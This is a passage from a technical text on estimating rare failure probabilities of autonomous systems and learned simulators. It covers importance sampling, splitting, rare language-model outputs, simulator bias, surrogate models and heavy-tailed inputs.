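Four draws might look like this:

| Draw | Failure? | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | No | 0 |
| 4.8 | Yes | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5.1 | Yes | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6.0 | Yes | 0.03 × 10⁻⁶ |

Their average is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is three times too high but close to the right order of magnitude. The draw at 6.0 adds little to the average because such an extreme value is very unlikely under the nominal distribution.

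The number of draws needed depends on the average of the squared contributions. Here that average is exp(4.75²) · P(x > 9.5), or about 6.6 × 10⁻¹², which is 6.4 times the square of p_sim. Subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.4 per draw. A relative error of 10% corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01, so the tester needs about 540 draws instead of 100 million.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide this variance into two parts:

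relative variance per draw = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

Here r is the share of draws that fail, and χ² measures how much the proposal changes the relative probabilities of the failures. In the example, r is 0.5, so the first part is 1 and the second is 4.4. Moving the centre out to 6 would make 89% of draws fail, but it would double the number needed, to about 1,100, because most draws would land on very unlikely failures.

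A proposal that is too narrow is worse. If the Gaussian centered at 4.75 had a standard deviation of 0.7 or less, the estimate's variance would be infinite, because values far beyond 4.75 would be drawn so rarely that their weights would grow without limit.

### Weights over a whole episode

In an episode, chance enters at every time step, so the weight is a product:

W = [p(x₁ | s₁)/q(x₁ | s₁)] × … × [p(x_T | s_T)/q(x_T | s_T)],

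where s_t is the state at step t and x_t is the disturbance. Any randomness that the tester leaves alone has the same probability under both distributions and cancels. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, rely on this to test systems whose internal randomness they can sample but not calculate. The tester needs probability ratios only for the quantities that the proposal changes. A learned simulator with explicit output probabilities provides these ratios, as does the Gaussian noise of a diffusion model.

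Long products can make the weights extremely uneven. If the Gaussian example were part of an episode with 100 other disturbances that have no effect on the failure, and the proposal shifted each of them by 0.3 standard deviations, each shift would multiply the average squared weight by exp(0.3²), or about 1.09. Together, the 100 shifts would multiply it by 8,100, and the tester would need about 5 million episodes instead of 540. With 200 shifts, the tester would need about 40 billion episodes, 400 times as many as with plain sampling. In practice, one or two episodes end up with nearly all the weight, which statisticians call *weight degeneracy*.

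Video models are especially vulnerable because they have so many noise entries. Shifting each of Vista's 921,600 entries by 0.005 standard deviations would multiply the average squared weight by about 10 billion, unless the shifts helped cause the failure.

The zero-variance proposal avoids this problem. When the tester controls all the randomness, its step-by-step form is

q*(x | s) = p(x | s) · V(s, x)/V(s),

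where V(s) is the probability of eventual failure from state s, and V(s, x) is that probability once disturbance x has occurred. For example, an aircraft might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing from its current state. If a gust with a probability of 1% would raise that chance to 1 in 20, the proposal should generate the gust half the time. If a disturbance makes no difference, V(s, x) equals V(s) and the proposal leaves its probability unchanged. The difficulty is that V at the start of the episode is p_sim itself, so testers have to learn an approximation.

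### Learning the proposal

The cross-entropy method, which testers also use for falsification, can learn a proposal distribution if the tester makes two changes. First, when fitting the next distribution to the 10% of episodes that came closest to failure, the tester counts each episode in proportion to its importance weight. Second, once at least 10% of a batch passes the real failure threshold, the tester selects episodes by that threshold instead and uses the weighted episodes to estimate p_sim.

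In the Gaussian example, with large batches and a fixed width, the centre of the proposal moves from 0 to about 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and finally 4.9. The weights keep the fit tied to the nominal distribution. Without them, the proposal would keep moving outwards, towards less and less likely failures.

The simplest version for episodes uses the same disturbance distribution at every step. This works poorly when the dangerous disturbance depends on the situation. For instance, pushing an inverted pendulum to the right brings a fall closer if it already leans right, but helps the controller if it leans left.

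Corso and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose the disturbance distribution from the current state, using reinforcement learning methods. They tested it on a pendulum that falls in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes, each 20 steps long. Every estimate used 50,000 episodes, in which plain sampling would find about one failure. In the version with continuous disturbances, a network with a single proposal distribution produced estimates that were 51% too low on average, because it tended to find only one of the two ways to fall. With two proposals, each specialised in one direction, and the average error fell to 10%. The test could hardly have shown a smaller error, because the reference value came from 5 million plain episodes with about 100 failures and was itself uncertain by 10%.

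*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) approximates the step-by-step formula by updating the estimate of V after every step, without waiting for the episode to end. The paper tests this in a small grid world where the agent can get stuck or run into lava, with a failure probability of about 4 in 1,000. The method's estimate of that probability settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. The reduction in simulated time steps was smaller, about ninefold, because the method's episodes were longer.

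*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* introduces a method called SPAIS, which keeps a collection of episodes. For each one, SPAIS draws a new episode from the current proposal and accepts it as a replacement with a probability that depends on how the two episodes' weights compare. It smooths the sharp boundary between failure and success, so a near miss counts for more than an uneventful episode. SPAIS then fits the proposal to the updated collection and repeats the process.

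The table gives the average error over ten trials of 50,000 episodes each.

| System | Failures per 100,000 episodes | Steps | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Corso and colleagues' method | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 100 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
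| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 6.6 | 200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The cross-entropy proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction and mostly sent the other aircraft below the one under test. SPAIS covered both directions in each system. On the pendulum, a single state-dependent proposal was enough because it learned to push the way the pendulum was already leaning.

The comparison may understate the older method's accuracy. Corso and colleagues reported a 10% error with two proposals on a pendulum with the same failure probability, so the 47% probably comes from a version with one proposal. These systems are small compared with a video model. The F-16 test has 1,200 random numbers per episode, and Corso and colleagues report that their methods failed in early trials with many disturbances per step.

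### Proposals from a predicted risk score

Another way to build a proposal is to train a model that predicts which situations are dangerous. A good policy provides few failures to learn from, so Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained their predictor on failures from earlier, weaker versions of the same policy. One of their policies kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed about once in 110,000 episodes. By choosing starting positions that the predictor rated as dangerous, they typically found a failure within 33 episodes.

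To estimate the failure probability, they sample starting situations in proportion to p(x)·√f(x), where p(x) is how common situation x is and f(x) is its predicted failure probability. The square root is the best choice when the tester controls only the start and the outcome remains uncertain. If one situation is 100 times as likely to end in failure as another and equally common, the tester should run it 10 times as often. Running it 100 times as often would leave too few episodes for the safer situations, whose failures have larger weights in the estimate. The method assumes that the final policy fails in similar ways to its predecessors. If f is zero for a situation that can end in failure, the tester never runs that situation and the estimate is biased.

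*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a risk score to choose both training data and tests for robots. The criticality world model takes either the current situation and a possible disturbance, or just the starting scene, and outputs a score for the risk of failure. The episodes run in a conventional simulator or on a real robot, not in the world model.

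The score does not have to be an accurate probability, because the importance weights correct for how often the proposal chooses each scenario. He and colleagues also use *defensive importance sampling*, drawing a fraction ε of the scenarios by ordinary sampling so that no weight can exceed 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, a failure that the model rated as almost risk-free counts at most ten times as much as it would under plain sampling. In the worst case, the tester needs about 1/ε times as many episodes as with plain sampling.

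In one test, a four-legged robot walked over simulated bumps, with the terrain sampled from the proposal. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 3.6 in 10,000, so plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures in 120,000 episodes. With the risk score, the policy failed at least 681 times. However, He and colleagues use the same model to choose both training data and test scenarios. If the model underestimates a danger, that danger could be scarce in both, so the policy could remain weak against it and the test would likely miss the weakness.

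Defensive sampling limits the weights but does little to find a rare failure that the rest of the proposal misses. Corso and colleagues found that it did not improve their results, and suggest as one reason that the nominal part of the mixture never produced a failure. (One sentence in their appendix states that it did help, but the explanation after it supports the opposite.)

### Precise estimates that miss a kind of failure

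Suppose the policy in the Gaussian example also fails when x is below −3. The true failure probability is then about 1.35 in 1,000. The proposal centred at 4.75 would produce a value below −3 about once in 200 trillion draws, so a tester who made 540 draws would almost certainly see only failures above 4.75. The tester would estimate a failure probability of about one in a million, with an apparent error of about 10%, although the true probability is more than 1,000 times as high.

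The estimate is still mathematically unbiased, because over trillions of repeated tests, the occasional draw below −3 would have enough weight to make the average correct. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that when the proposal covers only one of two failure regions, the estimate is very likely to settle near the probability of that region alone, and the error calculated from the sample gives no adequate warning. In one of the paper's tests, a cross-entropy proposal with a single Gaussian found only one of two failure regions and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, while reporting an error of less than 5% in most cases. The same method performed well with two Gaussians.

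A common check on the weights is the *effective sample size*,

(W₁ + … + W_n)² / (W₁² + … + W_n²).

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are the same and is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. He and colleagues ran 50 trials in which a real robot arm had to place a banana on a plate, and reported an effective sample size of 12.4. This low figure makes the failure estimate look less precise than it is, because it includes the weights of successful trials, which contribute nothing to that estimate. Their 95% interval for the original policy's failure rate ran from 6.2% to 16.7%. Fifty ordinary trials with the same failure rate would have given a wider interval, roughly 2% to 20%. The effective sample size over all draws is also tiny in the Gaussian example, although the estimate is good.

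Calculating the effective sample size from failures alone is more informative, but it still cannot reveal a kind of failure that never occurred in the sample. In the example with two failure regions, the failures above 4.75 have the same well-behaved weights as before. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed effective sample size can remain high no matter how badly the proposal covers the failures it has missed. The interval reported by He and colleagues has a similar limitation, because they calculated it by resampling their 50 trials.

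Plain sampling provides an independent check. Three thousand ordinary draws would contain about four values below −3, which would be practically impossible if the failure probability were one in a million. This check works only if failures are common enough to appear in the plain sample. For rarer failures, comparing several importance-sampling methods can help. In a car-following test, two methods gave lower estimates than two others. Arief and colleagues concluded that the lower estimates were probably too low, because all four methods were more likely to underestimate than to overestimate.

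Using several proposals at once makes it less likely that all of them miss the same failures. If M proposals each supply the same number of episodes, the tester can treat the episodes as draws from the average of the proposals and use the weight

w(x) = p(x) / [(q₁(x) + … + q_M(x))/M].

A failure that is unlikely under one proposal then gets a moderate weight as long as another proposal produces it often. But extra proposals do not always spread out. In Corso and colleagues' test with discrete disturbances, the cross-entropy method's estimates were about 50% too low whether it used one proposal or four.

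### An upper bound on the failure probability

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, avoids underestimating the failure probability by aiming for an upper bound. It assumes *orthogonal monotonicity*: if a set of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme also causes a failure. So if a car copes with a gust of strength 2 and a sensor error of 3, it also copes with every combination in which neither is larger. Each test without a failure therefore rules out failures in a box of milder disturbances.

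Deep-PrAE treats everything outside these boxes as a possible failure. A neural network draws a smoother boundary around the safe region, and Deep-PrAE tightens this boundary until everything inside it also lies inside the boxes. An optimiser then finds the most likely point in each part of the region outside the boundary, and Deep-PrAE places a Gaussian proposal at each of these points. Importance sampling with these proposals estimates the probability of falling outside the boundary. Since every actual failure lies outside it, the estimate can fall below p_sim only through sampling error. This stage uses the network's boundary, so it needs no further simulation.

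In the car-following test, the car ahead changed its acceleration at random 15 times in a minute. Deep-PrAE needed 42 Gaussians, compared with 5,644 when the method used the boxes directly. If the network is poor, the bound becomes loose but remains valid.

However, many driving situations violate the assumption that the guarantee depends on. A pedestrian who walks slightly faster may step in front of the car, while one who walks much faster may already be across. The noise entries of a video model have no natural order from mild to extreme. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no guarantee for such systems, and suggest training a network to translate the disturbances into a form where the assumption holds.

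### Rare outputs of language models

Language models are a useful test case for these methods because they compute the exact probability of every token (piece of text) they generate. A learned simulator with categorical outputs has the same structure, so the weight of a full output is again a product of ratios, one per step. Yang and colleagues (September 2026) estimate how often a model produces a particular rare output for a fixed prompt.

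Their proposal is a copy of the model with slightly altered parameters. They train it to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original model at each step. The penalty becomes stronger when the importance weights grow too uneven. It is meant to prevent *under-coverage*, where the proposal makes some versions of the event much more common but not others. Those other versions have very large importance weights but rarely appear in the samples, so most estimates are too low.

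Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most were the appearance of a particular token in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". For these, they could calculate accurate reference values by adding up the probability the model gave the token at each step until it appeared, including in continuations where it never did. On 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of 15 of the right answer, using 128 outputs per estimate after training.

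That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that one policy fails twice as often as another. The method's efficiency relative to plain sampling also depends heavily on how rare the event is. Training took 38,400 outputs per event. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method still needed at least 800 times fewer outputs than plain sampling on average. For one event with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, it needed about 60 times as many.

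Yang and colleagues also explain why squared relative error, the usual measure of accuracy, can favour estimators that miss failures. An estimate of zero has an error of 1, while one ten times too high has an error of 81. An estimator that almost always reports far too little can therefore look better than one that is occasionally too high. The paper instead measures how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the truth, so an estimate of zero has infinite error.

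Their events were easy to train for, because training could directly raise the probability of the required token. When an event required three particular words in any order, the largest saving, with training included, was elevenfold. For failures such as an AI agent deleting important data, the tester needs a substitute signal, such as the probability that the agent issues a delete command. If this signal leaves out some way of causing the failure, the penalty cannot correct that omission.

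### Splitting

Splitting needs no proposal and no probability densities. It divides the path to failure into stages that are each fairly common. A probability of 10⁻⁶, for example, is the product of six stages with a probability of 0.1. For a car, the stages could be ever smaller distances to another road user:

1. Run N episodes under the nominal distribution and record how close each one comes to a collision.
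2. Set the first level at the distance that 10% of the episodes reach.
3. Save the full state of each of these episodes at the moment it first reaches the level.
4. Start N new episodes from copies of the saved states, with fresh random numbers.
5. Set the next level at the distance that 10% of the new episodes reach, and repeat until at least 10% end in a collision.
6. Multiply the fractions from all the stages.

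If the stages were independent, the relative variance would be about 6 × 9/N. A relative error of 10% would then require 5,400 episodes per stage, or 32,400 in total, though later episodes would be shorter because they start partway through. Using only two stages with a probability of 0.001 each would require about 400,000 episodes for the same error. The stages are not actually independent, because many copies share the same early history, so the tester needs more episodes than this.

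Splitting suits many learned simulators because their states are easy to save and copy. A latent dynamics model's state is a list of numbers, and a video model's state is mostly its recent frames. The tester also has to save the policy's memory and give each copy different random numbers, so a video generator with fixed seeds would need new ones for each copy.

If all the randomness enters at the start, as in a single video clip, copying a later state achieves nothing. The tester can instead make small changes to the noise behind an episode that reached the current level, a version of splitting called *subset simulation*. For Gaussian noise, one suitable change is

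new noise = √(1 − b²) · old noise + b · fresh noise,

where b is between 0 and 1. The tester keeps the new noise if the resulting video still reaches the level, and otherwise keeps the old. Mixing independent Gaussian noise in these proportions produces Gaussian noise again, so the search stays in the typical set without StressDream's penalties and also yields a probability. But it is slow. At one to two minutes per clip, 32,400 clips from Vista would take between three and seven weeks on one graphics card.

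Splitting also requires a score that measures progress towards failure. StressDream's log-odds of a "yes" from a vision-language model could serve as one, although it may not rise steadily as a failure approaches. A poor score can make splitting miss failures, much as a poor proposal does in importance sampling. For example, if the score is the distance to the car ahead, the first stage discards most episodes in which a cyclist is about to swerve. In Arief and colleagues' test with two failure regions, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. It is therefore worth repeating the whole procedure several times and checking how many of the original episodes the final failures descend from. If nearly all the failures descend from one or two episodes, the estimate is unreliable.

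*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sharp levels with gradual ones. Each stage multiplies an episode's nominal density by exp(−β·d), where d is the episode's distance from failure. Setting β to zero gives the nominal distribution, and increasing it makes episodes far from failure less likely, until almost only failures remain. The failure probability is again a product of ratios between neighbouring stages, with a final correction for episodes that have not quite failed.

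The gradual version lets the method use gradients, which show how to change the disturbances to bring an episode closer to failure, whereas a sharp level only determines whether an episode passes. Sinha and colleagues estimate each ratio from samples of both neighbouring distributions, which works best when the two overlap. They increase the overlap with a neural network that transforms both distributions into approximately the same Gaussian. Unlike basic splitting, the method needs the nominal density and gradients through the simulator and the policy, or a good approximation of those gradients. Sinha and colleagues take the nominal distribution as given, so every failure they count is a failure in the modelled world.

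## How simulator error enters the estimate

Importance sampling and splitting estimate p_sim, but the tester ultimately needs p_real. The total error of an estimate is the sum of two parts:

estimate − p_real = (estimate − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real).

The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks when the tester runs more episodes or finds a better proposal. The second is the simulator bias, which does not depend on the number of episodes or the proposal. A confidence interval comes from the scatter among the sampled episodes, so it covers only the sampling error. *Robust Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulations with Uncertain Parametric Input Model* (Baik, Byon and Ko, 2023) makes the same point about simulation in general, that variance reduction saves computation but does not reduce uncertainty about the input model.

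The bias also enters through the importance weights. In the weight p(x)/q(x), the numerator is the nominal probability of the episode. Xu and colleagues label this the environment's "ground truth", and their estimate converges to the failure probability under it. In a learned simulator, the numerator is itself a prediction. (Rare outputs of language models are an exception, because the sampled model is itself the system under test and p_sim is the quantity the tester wants.)

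### A spread that is 5% too small

In the Gaussian example, the disturbance x has a standard deviation of 1 and the policy fails when x exceeds 4.75, so p_real is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose a simulator has learned a standard deviation of 0.95. The failure threshold is then 4.75/0.95 = 5 simulated standard deviations from the mean, and p_sim is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

| Simulated spread | Threshold in simulated standard deviations | p_sim | Compared with p_real |
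|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too small | 5.28 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 16 times too low |
| 5% too small | 5.00 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 times too low |
| 1% too small | 4.80 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 21% too low |
| Correct | 4.75 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Correct |
| 5% too large | 4.52 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 times too high |

With the spread 5% too small, a good proposal needs about 570 draws for a relative error of 10%. The 95% confidence interval would typically run from 2.3 to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, which excludes the true value. Using 100 times as many draws would narrow the interval to between 2.8 and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, making the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

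The error is hard to see in common outcomes. The real probability that x exceeds 1 is 15.9%, and the simulated probability is 14.6%. The relative gap is much larger at the more extreme values of x where failures occur.

If the disturbance really is Gaussian, about 30,000 recorded values are enough to estimate its mean and spread, and from those p_real, with a relative error of 10%. Counting failures would take 100 million episodes. But nearly all of the 30,000 values lie within four standard deviations of the mean, so the estimate relies on the Gaussian formula for anything beyond that. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the estimate can change when another formula fits the same data. For a dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, the probability of exceeding 16.3 is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶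 under a fitted Gaussian and about 1,000 times higher under a generalised Pareto distribution, whose tail falls off much more slowly.

Extreme value theory is a more principled choice. Under fairly general conditions, the values above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, so statisticians fit one to the largest observations. Ahn and colleagues tested this method in one experiment with a target probability of about 10⁻⁶. Even with more than a billion samples, the estimate was not within 10% of the truth for any threshold they tried. They estimate that plain counting would need about 480 million samples for that accuracy, and conclude that it may be the better method even for probabilities as low as one in a million.

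### Errors that build up over an episode

An episode has many steps, and the simulator can be slightly wrong at each one. A standard measure of this error is the *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that for every state and action, the simulated next-state distribution is within total-variation distance e of the real one. How far apart can p_sim and p_real be after T steps?

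Imagine an episode whose first k steps happen in the real world and whose remaining steps happen in the simulator, and let r_k be its probability of failure. Then r₀ is p_sim, r_T is p_real, and

p_sim − p_real = (r₀ − r₁) + (r₁ − r₂) + … + (r_{T−1} − r_T).

The two episodes in each bracket differ only in where one step takes place. Changing that step moves at most a share e of the probability to other next states. Since the chance of eventual failure from any state lies between 0 and 1, each bracket is at most e in size. There are T brackets, so

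|p_sim − p_real| ≤ Te.

For an episode of 200 steps with p_real = 10⁻⁶, guaranteeing an error below half of p_real requires e to be at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. No tester could realistically demonstrate that. Even if a tester could tell whether the simulator would have got each recorded step wrong, the rule of three would require 1.2 billion steps without a mistake, or six million real episodes. Three million real episodes without a failure would be enough to put p_real itself below 10⁻⁶.

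The bound is related to the *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The original lemma bounds the error in total reward, and that bound grows with the square of the episode's effective length because a wrong state can reduce the reward at every later step. A failure counts only once, so its bound grows in proportion to T. The survey also describes a version that includes a second source of error, the difference between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data. For example, a simulator that is accurate in the states human drivers visited may be less accurate in the states a new policy reaches.

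*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) replaces the sum with a product. If the simulated and real distributions overlap by at least 1 − e at every step, they overlap by at least (1 − e)^T after T steps, so the two failure probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)^T. With e = 0.01 and T = 200, this gives 0.87, while Te gives 2, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Lobel and Parr also show that their bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions. In their worst case, the real system stays in a good state forever, while the simulated one falls into a bad state with probability e at each step and never leaves it. But the refinement makes almost no difference for rare failures. With the same T and e = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, both formulas give about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

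### Which errors matter

The mis-scaled Gaussian shows how pessimistic these bounds can be. Using a standard deviation of 0.95 instead of 1 gives a total-variation distance of about 0.025, nearly all of it from ordinary values of x. The bound therefore allows p_sim to differ from p_real by up to 0.025. The actual difference is only 7 × 10⁻⁷, although that is still most of p_real.

To see which errors count, take one bracket from the sum above. It equals the average, over the states that real episodes have reached by then, of

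Σ [P_sim(s′ | s) − P_real(s′ | s)] · V_sim(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and V_sim(s′) is the simulated probability of eventual failure from s′. If an error only changes the colour of a distant building, and the policy ignores the colour, then it moves probability between states with the same V_sim and contributes nothing. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If V_sim varies by no more than 10⁻⁴ among the next states that the simulator confuses, the bound falls from Te to 10⁻⁴ · Te. In the 200-step example, e could then be as large as 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

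Close to a failure, V_sim can vary by nearly 1. Suppose that in one real episode per million, a car reaches a state from which it crashes at the next step, but the simulator always produces a near miss instead. With 200-step episodes, the simulator is wrong in only one step out of 200 million, yet p_sim is zero. The pessimistic formula gives the exact error here, 200 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, if e is the average error per step.

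Training does little to prevent such an error. Many simulators are trained to maximise the average log-likelihood of everything in the recordings. If an outcome has a real probability of one in a million and the simulator makes it one in a billion, that average falls by only about six millionths. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, construct an extreme case in which a model is used to choose the better of two computer programs by predicting their execution logs. One entry in each log records success and ten others are irrelevant, but the model has to use a single rate for all 11 entries in a program's log. The better program succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 30%, but the better program has far fewer of the irrelevant events. The best-fitting model therefore estimates a rate of about 16% for the better program and 85% for the worse one, and ranks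 the worse one higher every time. They designed this model to fail, and real simulators are much more flexible, but a simulator with high likelihood can still be inaccurate about the outcome of interest.

### Lessons from surrogate models

Structural engineers, who have studied a similar problem for decades, often replace a slow physical calculation with a fast approximation called a *surrogate model*. Let g(x) be the true safety margin, with failure at zero or below, and let ĝ(x) be the surrogate's value. The surrogate can misclassify x only if its error, |g(x) − ĝ(x)|, is at least as large as the margin |g(x)|. It can therefore have large errors where the outcome is clearly safe or clearly a failure without affecting the estimated failure probability.

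*Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a bound on the error in the failure probability. Earlier bounds on the absolute error were proportional only to the model's error, so they were of little use when the probability was tiny. For convex failure regions, Wagner and colleagues prove a bound that is also proportional to an approximation of the failure probability, calculated from the most likely failure. In the Gaussian example, if the surrogate's margin is off by at most 0.05, the estimate is at most 22% too low or 28% too high.

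Such a guarantee requires a limit on the model's error that holds for every input, including very rare ones. Wagner and colleagues study programs that solve known equations on a grid, where mathematicians can prove such a limit and a finer grid tightens it. A neural network trained on recordings has no comparable limit where it had no training data.

Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, show how much it helps to improve a surrogate in the right place. They first split the estimator's error into misclassification by the surrogate and sampling error, as in the decomposition above. Their method alternates between improving the proposal and running the true model on a few of the proposed points, chosen for being close to the estimated failure boundary and different from one another. They then retrain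 the surrogate on the results. One test had four separate failure regions with a total probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶:

| Method | Runs of the true model | Error of the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with the true model | 11,000 | 0.8% |
| Surrogate, refined near the boundary | 190 | 2.4% |
| Surrogate, refined at random proposed points | 210 | 39% |

A simpler remedy is to use the surrogate for clear cases and the true model for cases near the failure boundary. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (2015) cites a proof that sampling a surrogate alone can give a wrong answer no matter how accurate the surrogate is, because many outcomes may lie closer to the boundary than the surrogate's error. Running the true model on every sample within a suitable buffer zone around the boundary keeps the error below any chosen limit. The method is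 sensitive to the width of this zone. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) describes a later version that reduces this sensitivity by working through the samples iteratively until the estimate settles.

Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) warn that the error from replacing the true model with a surrogate is often difficult or impossible to quantify. They therefore use the surrogate only to build the proposal for importance sampling, and run the true model to determine which samples fail. A poor surrogate then requires more samples but does not bias the estimate, provided that the proposal covers every failure.

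All of these methods rely on a trusted model that is slow but available. For a learned simulator, the only fully trusted reference is the real world, so running the trusted model near the failure boundary would mean arranging thousands of real near-crashes.

### Missing failures and invented failures

Simulator error can hide real failures or create false ones. If the simulator gives every disturbance its real probability but sometimes gets the outcome wrong, then

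p_sim − p_real = (probability of invented failures) − (probability of missing failures).

Missed failures and invented failures can cancel. Suppose a policy fails on hardware in 10 of a million equally likely scenes, and the simulator reproduces 2 of those failures, misses 8 and invents 8 others. Then p_sim equals p_real, although the simulator is wrong about most of the failures. If the tester checks the simulated failures on hardware and discards the 8 invented ones, the estimate falls from 10 in a million to 2 in a million, five times too low. If engineers then fix the 2 confirmed failures, the corrected estimate is zero, but the policy still fails in 8 scenes per million.

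Estimates often miss failures because the simulator gives a real event zero probability, a problem called missing support. In importance sampling, a tester can widen a proposal that overlooks a failure, but this doesn't fix missing support. If a traffic model never generates a driver running a red light, the tester can write one into the scene and watch the policy crash. But the episode's importance weight is p(x)/q(x) with p(x) = 0, so the crash adds nothing to the estimate, and the tester still doesn't know how probable the failure is.

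A learned simulator can give an event far too low a probability, even though few simulators give any event a probability of exactly zero. A Gaussian output, for example, makes every value possible. If the real probability of an event is 10⁻⁷ and the simulated probability is 10⁻²⁰, a good proposal will find the event and accurately estimate the simulated probability, but that estimate will be too low by a factor of 10¹³. In a video model, the network that turns noise into images may be unable to produce the event, and changing the distribution of the noise does not fix this. That is probably why steering the original Vista failed to produce convincing collisions.

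### Rare events as combinations of common ones

One could therefore argue that the whole approach is circular, because a simulator trained on recordings with too few failures to count cannot supply the missing information about the failure rate.

A rare event can be a combination of common ones. Suppose a car crashes only when low sun dazzles the camera, the road is slippery and a pedestrian steps out late. Each of these happens in 1 of every 100 encounters, independently of the others, so all three happen together in one encounter per million. A set of 10⁵ recorded encounters would contain each event about 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate its probability with a relative error of about 3%. The product of the three estimates has a relative error of about 5.5%, even though the recordings probably contain no encounter with all three.

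A single event with a probability of 10⁻⁶, however, would be absent from the same recordings about 90% of the time, because its expected number of occurrences is 0.1. If it did occur once, its observed frequency would be ten times too high.

So the circularity argument is too strong. A simulator can add information by combining things it has learned separately, much as an engineer calculates a machine's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. The ACAS X study relied on this, since many of its near collisions arose from ordinary manoeuvres made at an unlucky moment.

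However, the calculation assumes independence, and even a small departure from it can change the result greatly. Suppose that in one encounter per thousand, a passing shower followed by low sun raises the probability of each event to 20%. In all other encounters the events remain independent, each with a probability just low enough to keep its overall frequency at 1%. The probability of all three together is now 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, so a simulator that treats them as independent underestimates it by a factor of about nine. This error would be hard to detect from the recordings, because any two of the events would coincide about 14 times in 10⁵ encounters instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

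A simulator can account for dependence between chance events by learning their shared causes. For example, it can learn that rain makes roads slippery and makes pedestrians hurry. Once it includes every shared cause, the remaining chance events may be independent given those causes. But the causes must be inferable from the recordings, and an unusual cause that affects several things at once is itself rare, so the recordings may not include it.

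Even if its probabilities are right, the simulator must predict the consequences correctly. It has to generate the image that a camera in sun glare would record of a pedestrian on a wet road, perhaps without an example in its training data. If the combination changes how things behave, such as by making the pedestrian slip, separate recordings of sun, rain and pedestrians may not show it.

### One large shock or many small ones

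Research on *tail-model uncertainty* shows more precisely when ordinary data are enough. *On the Impacts of Tail Model Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang and Lam, 2019) examines how missing information about extreme inputs affects estimates of rare events. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) addresses when ordinary data are enough for a simple kind of failure, in which the sum of n independent random inputs exceeds a high threshold. For example, several small delays might add up and make a car stop too late.

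The answer depends on how the sum usually becomes so large. If the inputs have light tails, as Gaussian inputs do, the typical failure combines many moderate shifts, each common enough to appear in the data. If the inputs have heavy tails, so that very large values are less rare, the typical failure comes from a single very large shock. The same car might stop late because one delay lasted ten seconds. If the data contain no such delay, a model that never generates values above the largest observed one misses almost all of the failure probability.

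In one experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the most extreme 0.1% of each input's distribution and recalculated failure probabilities of about 10⁻⁵. The new estimates missed nearly all of the true probability when the inputs had the heaviest tails, and missed less of it as the tails got lighter.

They also estimated probabilities from samples, using the observed values directly as the input model. For sums of ten inputs with a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, 1,000 observations gave reasonable estimates when the tails were light. Heavy tails required a million observations for similar accuracy. For sums of 100 inputs and a probability of about 10⁻⁷, even 100 million observations were not enough for some heavy-tailed inputs, and more than three quarters of the estimates were close to zero.

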